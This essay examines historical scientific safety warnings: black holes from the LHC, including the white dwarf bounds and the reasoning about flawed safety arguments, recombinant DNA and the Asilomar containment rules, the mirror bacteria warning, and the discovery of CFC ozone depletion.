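### An assurance that lasted two years

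The 1999 reviewers also assured readers that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Johnson describes how quickly this went out of date. The reviewers had assumed that space has three dimensions. In 2001 two groups of theorists worked out what would happen if it had extra dimensions, curled up too small for us to notice. Gravity could then be far stronger at very short distances, and CERN's next machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), might make a black hole every second.

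CERN's 2003 safety study accepted that the LHC would produce black holes if the new theory was right, but said that this did not matter because they would evaporate. Stephen Hawking had argued in 1974 that black holes lose mass by giving off radiation, and that smaller ones lose it faster. Most physicists believe this, but nobody has observed it. In 2004 William Unruh, who had helped to establish the theory, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that whether real black holes emit this radiation "remains an open question". Unruh later told the New York Times that critics of the LHC had missed his point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

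The 1999 assurance was weak because it relied on a law of gravity that might not hold at very small scales. The reviewers had compared the strength of gravity with what a black hole would need, and had found a shortfall so large that they thought it pointless to refine the estimate. A margin that large protects well against errors in the inputs, as it did for the ignition of the atmosphere, but not against an error in the law used to calculate it. Extra dimensions could change how gravity behaves at those scales. Nobody has shown that they exist, but once they were a serious possibility, the safety case could no longer assume that they didn't.

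### What white dwarfs rule out

*Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) therefore examined what would happen if black holes did not evaporate. Steven Giddings had co-written one of the 2001 papers, and Michelangelo Mangano worked at CERN. At each uncertain step they chose the pessimistic assumption, much as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had done in 1946.

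Most black holes made by colliding quarks would start out with an electric charge, and matter slows charged objects efficiently. The Earth would stop those with masses up to about 7 TeV (trillion electronvolts, a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass), and the Sun would stop heavier ones. The LHC was designed for collisions of 14 TeV. Cosmic rays have been causing such collisions for billions of years, so the survival of the Earth and the Sun rules out danger from charged black holes.

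That leaves neutral black holes. A black hole could become neutral by shedding its charge through a quantum process closely related to evaporation. To be dangerous, it would have to lose its charge without evaporating. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which that happens, but they assumed it anyway.

The gap in the cosmic-ray argument applies fully to neutral black holes, which interact with matter only through gravity. A fast one would travel through about three million kilometres of rock at the Earth's density before stopping, more than 200 times the planet's diameter. Most of those made at the LHC would also escape the Earth, but a few might be slow enough to stay.

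The next step was to calculate how fast a trapped black hole would grow. The rate depends on the number of dimensions and on the distance at which gravity returns to its familiar, weak form. The greater this distance, the further the black hole's strong pull extends. The table gives the results, with time counted as one of the dimensions.

| Dimensions | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Time to consume a white dwarf |
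|---|---|---|
| 5 (most dangerous version) | About 300,000 years | A few thousand years at most |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | Similar |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years or more | Up to 80 million years |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | Not used, because the heaviest black holes might pass through |

The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable long before the times in the last two rows have passed, so only the cases in the first two rows were a concern. To rule those out, Giddings and Mangano needed objects dense enough to capture a fast, neutral black hole.

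Neutron stars, the collapsed remains of large stars, are the densest candidates for stopping a black hole and could do so within a fraction of a millimetre. But they have magnetic fields of at least 100 million gauss, compared with about half a gauss for the Earth. A charged particle radiates energy as a magnetic field bends its path, so most cosmic rays would reach the surface with too little energy to produce collisions comfortably more energetic than the LHC's. Those arriving near the magnetic poles would keep more of their energy, but they are only about a thousandth of the total.

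Two processes could get around a neutron star's magnetic field. A cosmic ray could hit a companion star and make a neutral black hole, which the field would not affect as it flew into the neutron star. Neutrinos, which have no charge, could also reach the surface at full energy. However, the first process depends on how many cosmic rays are protons rather than heavier nuclei, and nobody had yet measured the neutrinos needed for the second. Giddings and Mangano considered neutron stars good evidence but did not want the case to depend on them.

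White dwarfs are the burnt-out cores of smaller stars, with about the mass of the Sun packed into a ball the size of the Earth. They are less dense than neutron stars, but their magnetic fields can be much weaker. A useful white dwarf must have roughly the Sun's mass or more, so that it can stop a black hole. Its field must be below a few hundred thousand gauss, so that energetic cosmic rays can reach it. It must also be at least 100 million years old, so that a black hole would have had time to form and grow.

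Giddings and Mangano listed eight known stars that seemed to qualify. Even on the pessimistic assumption that all cosmic rays are iron nuclei, such a star would trap more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years. If they were of a fast-growing kind, they would have destroyed the star long ago. One of the eight had a disputed mass, but the argument does not depend on all of them. With thousands of black holes expected in each star, the survival of even one star would be hard to attribute to luck.

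If gravity returns to its normal form at less than about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), black holes grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. If it does so at more than about 1.5 nanometres, they would have consumed the white dwarfs. These ranges overlap, so every possible distance falls into at least one of them. The white dwarfs' survival therefore rules out stable black holes that could consume the Earth before the Sun dies, though it does not rule out all stable black holes.

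The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disputed this in August 2008. According to Johnson, Plaga proposed a different model of how black holes behave and argued that black holes smaller than those Giddings and Mangano had considered might pass through a white dwarf. Giddings and Mangano answered the first objection within three weeks but did not mention the second. Plaga claimed only that some risk remained, and he suggested raising the LHC's energy in stages.

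CERN's official conclusions became stronger each time they were restated, although the evidence stayed the same. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance". The laboratory's safety group, made up of five of its own theorists including Mangano, relied on their work and reported "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then said that the work excluded "any possibility" of danger.

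Johnson lists the safety arguments in a table and marks the first two "abandoned". That is fair for the claim that no collider could make a black hole, but too harsh for the claim that such a black hole would evaporate. Giddings and Mangano defended evaporation at length, and examined white dwarfs in case that argument failed. We should trust people less when they have to replace a failed argument, but a second argument added to one that still stands should make us more confident in the conclusion.

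### The chance that the argument is wrong

Kent had asked what a bound means if the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what it means if the calculation might be wrong. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report provides only this number, because it cannot include the chance that its whole argument is mistaken. To get P(X), the reader has to add the second half of the formula, which covers the case where A is false.

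In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk. The possibility that it is flawed adds a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

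One in a thousand is a reasonable allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the top ones, and many flawed papers are not bad enough to retract. They also counted about 30 steps in the CERN theorists' strangelet argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of containing one, far larger than the risk it was supposed to bound. Their own paper is an example of such error, since it attributes the Castle Bravo accident to lithium-7, an explanation that the later Los Alamos simulations contradict.

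The formula can lower an estimate as well as raise it, because P(X) is a weighted average of the probability of X if the argument is sound and the probability of X if it is flawed. Doubt about the argument raises an estimate of one in a billion, since nearly any alternative is higher, and lowers a very high estimate for the opposite reason. Suppose an argument puts the probability of a disaster at 95 percent, but there is a 20 percent chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the disaster is only 5 percent likely. The corrected estimate is 0.8 × 95 percent plus 0.2 × 5 percent, or 77 percent.

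Ord and colleagues concluded that the 2008 safety report should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety. They supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. Even then, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15 percent, and they thought it overconfident to assume it was that low without a further argument.

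This is the weakest part of their case, because a flaw in a safety argument does not create a danger. If Giddings and Mangano had miscalculated how white dwarfs stop black holes, black holes would still evaporate, as far as anyone knows. A disaster would also require extra dimensions of a suitable size, which most physicists think unlikely, and a black hole that sheds its charge but does not evaporate. The combined probability could easily be far below 0.15 percent, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate it, and the conditions are not fully independent. The arguments about evaporation and charge both rely on quantum theory near a black hole, so one misunderstanding could undermine both. The white dwarf evidence is valuable mainly because it comes from astronomical observation instead.

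### Who was worried, and how to score them

Almost all particle physicists agreed that the colliders were safe. Johnson found that the prominent critics all came from outside the field. Besides Wagner and Plaga, they included Otto Rössler, a pioneer of chaos theory, who calculated that black holes from the LHC might destroy the Earth in a little over five years. Two journals rejected his work, and a gravity specialist whom CERN consulted found it invalid. Others criticised the process more than the physics. Francesco Calogero, a theoretical physicist, complained in 2000 that many colleagues seemed more concerned with public relations than with complete objectivity.

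Several opponents went to court. A Swiss court dismissed a case because a treaty gives CERN immunity in Switzerland, and the European Court of Human Rights refused to intervene, giving no reasons in its short email. In Hawaii, Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the American government, which had helped fund the LHC, for failing to prepare an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor treated the complaint as a real disagreement among scientists but ruled that she had no jurisdiction. By late 2009, when Johnson wrote, no court had considered whether the LHC was dangerous. He thought judges could do so without mastering the physics, by examining how new the theory was, how often earlier assurances had changed, and what the experts stood to lose. By those standards he found CERN's case unpromising, though he took no position on whether a court should stop the LHC.

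Johnson's tests are useful for deciding how closely to check an argument, but they can't show whether a black hole would destroy the Earth. The experts had an obvious interest in running their machines, they overstated their evidence, and one of their assurances failed within two years, but all the evidence since then supports their conclusion that the machines were safe.

Wagner's letter and Plaga's paper raised safety questions that deserved an answer, and Plaga stated explicitly what he thought the existing answer had missed. The danger was a false alarm rather than an averted harm, since nobody redesigned the colliders to prevent it. The LHC started at half its planned energy because an electrical fault had damaged it in 2008, not because of the warnings. The verdict is somewhat firmer for black holes than for strangelets, because the best astronomical bounds on strangelets have known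 loopholes and more of the case for safety depends on theory.

RHIC began colliding nuclei in 2000 and the LHC began colliding protons in 2009. In August 2008 the CERN physicist John Ellis told colleagues that the best way to end the argument was to get the LHC working, and that within weeks they would know that the safety group was right. Johnson objected that a black hole that needs 300,000 years to consume the Earth would still be unnoticeable after a few weeks. It would also be unnoticeable after a few decades, so the Earth's survival so far is almost exactly as likely with such a black hole as without one. That survival is strong evidence against Rössler's five-year scenario, however, because the LHC has operated close to its design energy since 2015.

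## Recombinant DNA: a fear answered by experiment

In the spring of 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to splice bacterial genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wondered whether bacteria would copy the viral DNA. She discussed the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor, and in June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, called Berg to object.

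According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Pollack's reasons were that SV40 can make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells and that *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium Berg meant to use, lives in the human gut. Berg consulted colleagues and that autumn postponed putting the spliced DNA into bacteria.

Biologists already had some evidence about SV40 itself, because it had contaminated polio vaccine in the late 1950s. At a conference on tumour viruses in January 1973, experts reviewed the evidence on the several million people who had received that vaccine and found no sign of extra cancers, though they wanted a fuller study. This was reassuring about the virus, but less so about bacteria that might carry its genes into the gut and keep copying them there.

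### The technique and the danger

Talbot explains the technique in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Many bacteria contain plasmids, small loops of DNA separate from their main chromosome. Biologists use an enzyme to cut a plasmid open, and use the same enzyme to cut up DNA from another organism, such as a fly, a frog or a person. In a test tube, some plasmids close up again with a piece of the foreign DNA inside. Biologists then put these plasmids back into bacteria, which copy the foreign DNA every time they divide. The added DNA is usually one gene or less, in a cell that has thousands.

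At first this took great skill. Then Mertz found that the enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA in a way that leaves "sticky" ends, which join readily to any other DNA cut the same way. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California told a meeting in New Hampshire that his group had joined two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. The next morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy chose Berg to lead the inquiry.

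His committee published its answer in July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight others pointed out that *E. coli* can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. New DNA put into it might therefore spread widely among people, animals and plants, with unpredictable effects. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

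- making plasmids that could give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where such bacteria did not already have it;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

They also urged caution, but not a pause, in putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, because many animal cells contain sequences resembling those of tumour viruses.

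The letter is a clear example of a safety question. It gave no probability of harm, described the concern as one of "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and admitted that there were few experimental data. Berg later told Katja Grace, who interviewed him for *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), that most of the committee privately thought the experiments carried little or no risk, but that nobody could say the risk was zero.

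Biologists could also break the question into parts. For a tumour-virus gene to cause an epidemic of cancer, a bacterium carrying it would have to escape the laboratory, then either settle in someone's gut or pass its plasmid to a bacterium that could. The viral DNA would have to get from the bacterium into human cells and change them, and the bacteria would have to spread to other people. Biologists could test several of these steps in a person or a mouse without risking the epidemic.

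### Four levels of containment

About 150 people, nearly all molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause, which they had kept to voluntarily for seven months. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk.

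| Level of risk | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that biologists can assess accurately and expect to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations that should not make the organism noticeably more harmful | No sucking of liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates sprays |
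| Moderate | A real chance of making something that causes disease or disrupts nature | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, weakened bacteria |
| High | Possible severe harm to staff or the public | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, weakened bacteria that have passed rigorous tests |

Experiments with tumour-virus DNA, which the 1974 letter had stopped, could now go ahead at the moderate level in weakened bacteria. The participants still wanted to defer a few experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

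The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the plan. A bacterium that needs a nutrient found only in the laboratory should die if it escapes, so this safeguard does not depend on people remembering to close the laboratory door. Berg and colleagues expected such strains to improve safety "by many orders of magnitude", and insisted that anyone relying on them test them first.

The scientists gave no probability either, and wrote that future research might well show many of the hazards to be smaller or less likely than they suspected. They also admitted that they knew little about whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside the lab, or whether added DNA would help or hinder them. According to Time's *Doomsday*, newspapers "erupted with scare headlines" after the conference. Anyone who judges the warning by those headlines will find a false prediction that the scientists had not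 made.

### Feeding the bacteria to people and mice

Most of the experiments used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s. After half a century in laboratories, it might have lost the ability to compete in a human gut. At Asilomar, the virologist Renato Dulbecco argued that it would have no advantage in the gut and would soon disappear.

Two British bacteriologists, E. S. Anderson and H. Williams Smith, tested this by having volunteers swallow K-12. They reported in Nature in 1975 that the bacteria vanished from the gut within about a week and seldom passed plasmids to the bacteria already living there. The plasmids that biologists preferred for splicing were safer still, because they could not move to another cell without help from a second plasmid. In later tests, adding foreign DNA did not help bacteria compete and usually left them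 worse off than their unmodified relatives.

These results suggested that K-12 was unlikely to settle in people, but they did not show what would happen if a bacterium carrying a tumour virus reached the gut. A team at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) chose polyoma virus to find out. Polyoma causes tumours in rodents and infects mice very easily, so if bacteria could deliver a working virus, the mice should become infected.

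The team first needed to know how infectious the viral DNA was by itself. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than whole virus particles. Injecting between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram was still enough to infect a typical mouse. But mice that ate microgram quantities did not become infected, so the DNA was evidently far less infectious through the gut.

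In the main experiment, reported in Science the same month, the team spliced the complete polyoma genome into a plasmid and grew it in a specially weakened strain of K-12. They then gave the living bacteria to mice, by mouth or by injection, and none of the mice became infected. However, when the team joined two copies of the viral genome end to end, the purified DNA could infect mice if injected, probably because the two copies can recombine and release one intact virus genome. Splicing therefore did not always make viral DNA harmless, although injecting purified DNA is an artificial route and the DNA was far less infectious than the virus itself.

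If gut bacteria delivered tumour viruses efficiently, some of the mice that swallowed the bacteria should have caught polyoma, but none did. The experiment is strong evidence against that hypothesis for polyoma, K-12 and mice. Together with the feeding studies, it also makes the original scenario, in which a laboratory bacterium escapes and spreads a tumour virus through the population, very implausible.

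The polyoma tests did not settle every question. They covered only one virus, and the K-12 strain they used is much weaker than the wild *E. coli* that someone might use instead. They looked for infection, which appears within weeks, whereas a viral gene might take years to cause a cancer. They also did not address bacteria with added resistance or toxin genes, which would be dangerous without ever infecting a human cell.

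The weakened strains were also less weak than biologists had supposed. The geneticist George Church told Grace that his group had retested bacteria that depended on laboratory nutrients because a gene for making some necessary substance had been removed. Wild *E. coli* still make that substance and release it when they break open. The disabled strains survived in the presence of broken wild cells, which are plentiful in sewers and intestines. Nothing bad came of this, but if the spliced genes had been dangerous, one of the main defences would have been less effective than expected.

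### How the rules were relaxed

The NIH issued its first guidelines in the summer of 1976. They banned some experiments and gave each of the others two ratings. The first set the type of laboratory required, from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology room, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves built into airtight cabinets. The second set how weak the bacteria had to be. Any scientist with NIH money had to comply, and private companies generally did so voluntarily.

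In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. By early 1978 Berg himself thought the earlier fears had been exaggerated and opposed legislation. By then biologists had reported more than 250 studies using the technique, with no sign of harm.

In December 1978 the NIH lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted the safest classes. Talbot records further changes about every three months until August 1982, nearly all of which loosened the rules. By 2015, according to Grace, the rules placed few constraints on this research.

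The Falmouth workshop and the large revision of 1978 both came before the polyoma papers were published. The first relaxation therefore rested mainly on what specialists in gut bacteria knew about K-12, and they could have told the molecular biologists some of this in 1974. Few people at Asilomar knew much about infectious disease. Boyer, who attended, later said that they had gone in "not knowing much about microbiology".

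In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a review board. Its members included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few additions. This somewhat supports Johnson's view in the collider dispute that people without technical training can judge a scientific risk.

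### Was the pause worth it?

James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter and soon regretted it. He recalled a delay of a couple of years during which he "just thought about regulations, not about science". Many biologists now say the committee should have known better, because microbes in nature take up foreign DNA all the time. This resembles the cosmic-ray argument for colliders, which also points out that the feared process was already happening in nature.

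But biologists did not know in 1975 how common such exchanges were, as Grace points out. The bacteriologist Bernard Davis argued at the time that natural selection would eliminate most new combinations. He was right, but the worry was about the exceptions. Berg has conceded that the committee overestimated the risks, while maintaining that caution was sensible without data. But in March 1977, at the height of the political fight, he told a television interviewer that he did not know whether he would do it again, Distillations reports.

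The pause lasted seven months and covered a limited set of experiments. Much of the delay that Watson complained about came from the later guidelines, which the NIH did not loosen substantially for about two and a half years. A stronger criticism of the biologists is that they could have organised the feeding and polyoma experiments sooner, since those results justified lifting the restrictions.

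The precautions also had benefits that did not depend on the danger being real. Biochemists with no training in handling microbes had been pouring gallons of bacterial culture down the drain, which horrified experienced colleagues. The guidelines forced these biochemists to learn better habits. But Grace doubts that the same process would have been adequate for a serious danger. Scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky, and many at Asilomar were anxious to avoid government regulation. It is unclear whether they would have agreed to stop a large part of their field if the evidence had looked worse.

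Other critics thought the meeting had considered the wrong risks. The historians Susan Wright and Sheldon Krimsky objected that it had concentrated on accidents in research laboratories and left out weapons and commercial use. *Dealing With Experts*, from Science for the People, an organisation of radical scientists, called the technology's ultimate uses "probably the gravest threat". The organisers had excluded weapons because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the power to do anything about them. But one of the conference's working groups thought military use might be the greatest danger and wanted a treaty to forbid it.

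These critics had a point about weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that its weapons programme had used recombinant DNA to try to make microbes more virulent and drug-resistant. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, still thinks natural microbes would make more promising weapons than artificial ones. Even so, the safety record of ordinary laboratories is not evidence about the risk from people who are trying to cause harm.

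That record is very good. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without incident. If there were 300 million, each with the same small chance of an accident, a clean record would put that chance below about one in 100 million, with 95 percent confidence. Like the bounds that Kent criticised, this sounds safer than it is, because it would still allow about three accidents in the next 300 million experiments. Most of the experiments also involved harmless genes, so they provide little evidence about the risk of the few that did not. Krimsky adds that laboratories had no programmes to check whether their staff were becoming infected, so small failures could have gone unnoticed.

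An experiment with mousepox, a virus of mice, shows why the exceptions deserve attention. Researchers added a gene for an immune-system protein, expecting the virus to become less harmful, but it became more harmful. Church, who described the case to Grace, still thinks a serious accident is very unlikely, because someone would have to make a dangerous organism, release it, and give it the means to survive in the wild, all by mistake.

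The 1974 letter should therefore count as a question about whether recombinant DNA research was dangerous, and the answer was mostly no. Experiments showed directly that the alarm about K-12 carrying ordinary genes was false. The verdict is less clear for toxin genes and highly dangerous microbes. Scientists handled these under strict containment or not at all, so the absence of accidents might mean that the danger was small or that the precautions worked. The threat was also immediate, which is one reason AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) gave Asilomar only 5.70 out of 10 for foresight.

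### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, the biologist Kate Adamala and 37 co-authors published another such warning in *Science*, "Confronting risks of mirror life", about organisms that do not exist. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself but had given it up.

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and DNA, but a whole cell is much harder to make, and Adamala and her co-authors thought one was at least a decade away.

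They argue that because living things recognise and digest each other's molecules largely by shape, our immune defences might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Our enzymes would also struggle to cut up its proteins, a step that normally helps the body make antibodies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in it, and many predators could not digest it. The mirror bacterium might feed on simple nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. If all this is right, it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and few natural enemies would stop it spreading. Adamala and her co-authors recommended that nobody make one unless new evidence shows it would be safe.

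One objection to the warning is that a mirror bacterium might starve, because most nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for it. The scientists who issued the warning replied that some ordinary bacteria can already live on nutrients without handedness, and that an engineer could give a mirror bacterium the means to use others. Scientists also disagree about where research should stop. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued that mirror organisms remain a distant prospect and that research on mirror molecules should continue. Such molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. But a mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins cheaply, would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

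The reassuring evidence from the 1970s does not apply to mirror bacteria. K-12 with one extra gene was still a weak and familiar bacterium, and microbes had always exchanged genes in nature. A mirror bacterium would differ from ordinary bacteria in almost every molecule, and none is known in nature. Biologists can test parts of the argument without building one, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins or growing ordinary bacteria on nutrients without handedness. No laboratory has made a mirror bacterium, so the warning remains untested in 2026, and the dispute is still about which steps researchers should be free to take towards making one.

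## Ozone depletion: a warning confirmed by measurement

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, replaced flammable, corrosive or toxic refrigerants. They also worked well in spray cans, and Visionlearning's *Scientific Research* puts sales of CFC-powered aerosols at 2.3 billion a year by 1968. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned in *Nature* that these apparently harmless gases would damage the ozone layer.

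Ozone is oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

Chemists were already arguing about whether aircraft could harm the ozone layer. In 1971 Harold Johnston of Berkeley calculated that nitrogen oxides from a large fleet of supersonic airliners could destroy much of it. Congress had withdrawn funding for the American airliner a few months earlier, mainly for other reasons, and nobody built such a fleet. *Model Predictions*, part of an official review from 1985, lists stratospheric flight as the first threat that modellers studied, followed by CFCs and later by fertilisers. The dispute left chemists with models and reaction rates that Molina and Rowland could use.

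### From the spray can to the stratosphere

Their argument began with the fact that CFCs stay in the air. They barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out. They react with almost nothing in the lower atmosphere, and the sunlight that reaches the ground passes through them without breaking them up. Measurements by James Lovelock and others showed that the air contained roughly as much of the two main CFCs as factories had ever made, so nothing near the ground could be removing them quickly.

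CFCs are heavier than air, but they still spread upwards because winds mix the atmosphere much faster than gravity can separate its gases by weight. Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would last between 40 and 150 years before sunlight destroyed them.

That happens mostly between 20 and 40 kilometres up. Short-wave ultraviolet light gets that far down before oxygen and ozone absorb it, and it has enough energy to knock a chlorine atom off a CFC molecule. The chlorine then attacks ozone in two steps:

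Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Net result: O₃ + O → 2 O₂

Chlorine first takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO), which then loses that atom to a free oxygen atom. The chlorine can then start again, so it acts as a catalyst. Each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules, according to teaching notes from Columbia University. The cycle stops when chlorine reacts with something else, such as methane, and forms hydrogen chloride. This is often temporary, because hydroxyl (OH), a very reactive fragment of water, can release the chlorine.

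Molina and Rowland judged the scale of the problem by comparing CFCs with aircraft exhaust. If factories kept making CFCs at the 1972 rate, the stratosphere would eventually gain about 50 million chlorine atoms every second above each square centimetre of the Earth's surface. An earlier study had estimated that aircraft adding nitric oxide molecules at the same rate would remove 6 percent of the ozone. Chlorine monoxide also reacts with free oxygen six times as fast as the corresponding nitrogen compound.

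By 1974 chemists had measured CFCs in surface air, their absorption of ultraviolet light, and the laboratory rates of the main reactions. The rest of the warning was inference, because nobody had shown that CFCs were breaking up in the stratosphere, detected chlorine monoxide there, or observed any ozone loss caused by CFCs. Estimates of the speed of vertical mixing and the amount of hydroxyl were rough. Molina and Rowland pointed out that they had considered only reactions between gases, because chemists knew essentially nothing about how chlorine behaved on particles in the stratosphere.

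Their paper warned of possible "important consequences" and asked for better estimates, which is close to a safety question, but it gave no percentage for ozone loss. They soon made a forecast as well, which Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical account, gives as a loss of 7 to 13 percent over a century. They had also noticed the danger of waiting for proof. CFCs take years to reach the stratosphere and decades to break down, so any observed loss would keep growing for some time after production fell.

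### Four official estimates in eight years

The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, released two reports on 13 September 1976. *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* (1977) describes one as mainly about the chemistry and the other as mainly about the environmental effects. The Academy accepted the basic argument that CFCs deplete ozone and estimated how much ozone would eventually disappear if emissions continued at a steady rate. It then revised its estimate three times.

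| Year | Estimated eventual loss | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5 percent, with a range of 2 to 20 | First estimate |
| 1979 | 16.5 percent | A newly measured reaction rate implied more hydroxyl, which frees chlorine |
| 1982 | 5 to 9 percent | Other new rates implied less hydroxyl in the lower stratosphere |
| 1984 | 2 to 4 percent | Further revisions to the reaction rates |

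*New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported the second of these estimates, with half of the loss expected within 30 years. A British government report argued that scientists understood ozone too poorly for such figures to mean much. Its doubts look reasonable in hindsight, because the estimate more than doubled in three years and then fell by about four-fifths in five years, although nobody had refuted any step of the argument.

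The figure was unstable because it depended on the balance between many reactions, some of which release chlorine while others bind it. The Los Angeles Times (1986) counted at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 more driven by light, and scientists had only recently begun to measure most of the rates accurately. Like the designers of Castle Bravo, the Academy wanted a best estimate. But the claim that more CFCs would mean more chlorine and less ozone did not require exact rates. The Academy's 1976 range was wide enough to include every estimate it made over the next eight years.

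By 1984, according to Reason, the Academy thought that total ozone might increase. This is compatible with the last row of the table, which gives the effect of CFCs alone, because the Academy expected rising carbon dioxide and methane to offset the loss. Harvard researchers warned the same year that ozone loss could accelerate sharply if chlorine came to exceed the nitrogen compounds that help to lock it up. Still, anyone who thought at the time that the alarm had been exaggerated could cite the best official numbers available.

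### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in Nature that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was dropping sharply every spring. The October average had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1960s, from more than 300 Dobson units to about 200. A hundred Dobson units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick. According to *A Hole in the Sky*, scientists call the ozone layer thin when it falls below 220 units.

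The loss was so unexpected that the team at first suspected a faulty instrument and delayed publication. An American satellite had recorded the low values too, but the processing software had flagged them as probable errors. When NASA scientists reexamined the data, they found that the hole was the size of the continental United States.

No model had predicted this, mainly because the models included only reactions between gases. In those models, most of the chlorine in the lower stratosphere over Antarctica is held in hydrogen chloride (HCl) or chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), neither of which attacks ozone. The 1974 cycle also requires free oxygen atoms, which sunlight makes by splitting oxygen and ozone molecules. There are few of these atoms at that height when the sun is barely above the horizon.

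In 1986 Susan Solomon, Rowland and two colleagues proposed that clouds were responsible. Every winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, isolates the air over Antarctica. That air becomes so cold that clouds form even in the very dry stratosphere, and the two locked-up forms of chlorine react on the surface of the cloud particles:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas (Cl₂) into atoms. These destroy ozone through a second cycle, which Luisa and Mario Molina described in 1987:

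2 × (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂)

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

Net result: 2 O₃ → 3 O₂

This cycle needs no free oxygen atoms, so it works in the lower stratosphere, where most of the ozone is. Chlorine nitrate had helped lower the Academy's 1976 estimate because it holds chlorine in a form that does not destroy ozone, but reactions on cloud particles release that chlorine.

There were two rivals to the chlorine theory. Some meteorologists thought the winds had changed and were lifting ozone-poor air from below. Others thought a peak in solar activity had produced extra nitrogen oxides. To test these explanations, NASA flew a converted spy plane from southern Chile into the vortex in August and September 1987. Its instruments detected little nitrogen oxide and no sign of air rising from below, which counted against both rivals. They also detected more than a hundred times the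 usual amount of chlorine monoxide, and by mid-September ozone dropped sharply wherever chlorine monoxide rose. The flights could easily have contradicted the chlorine theory, so this result was strong evidence for it.

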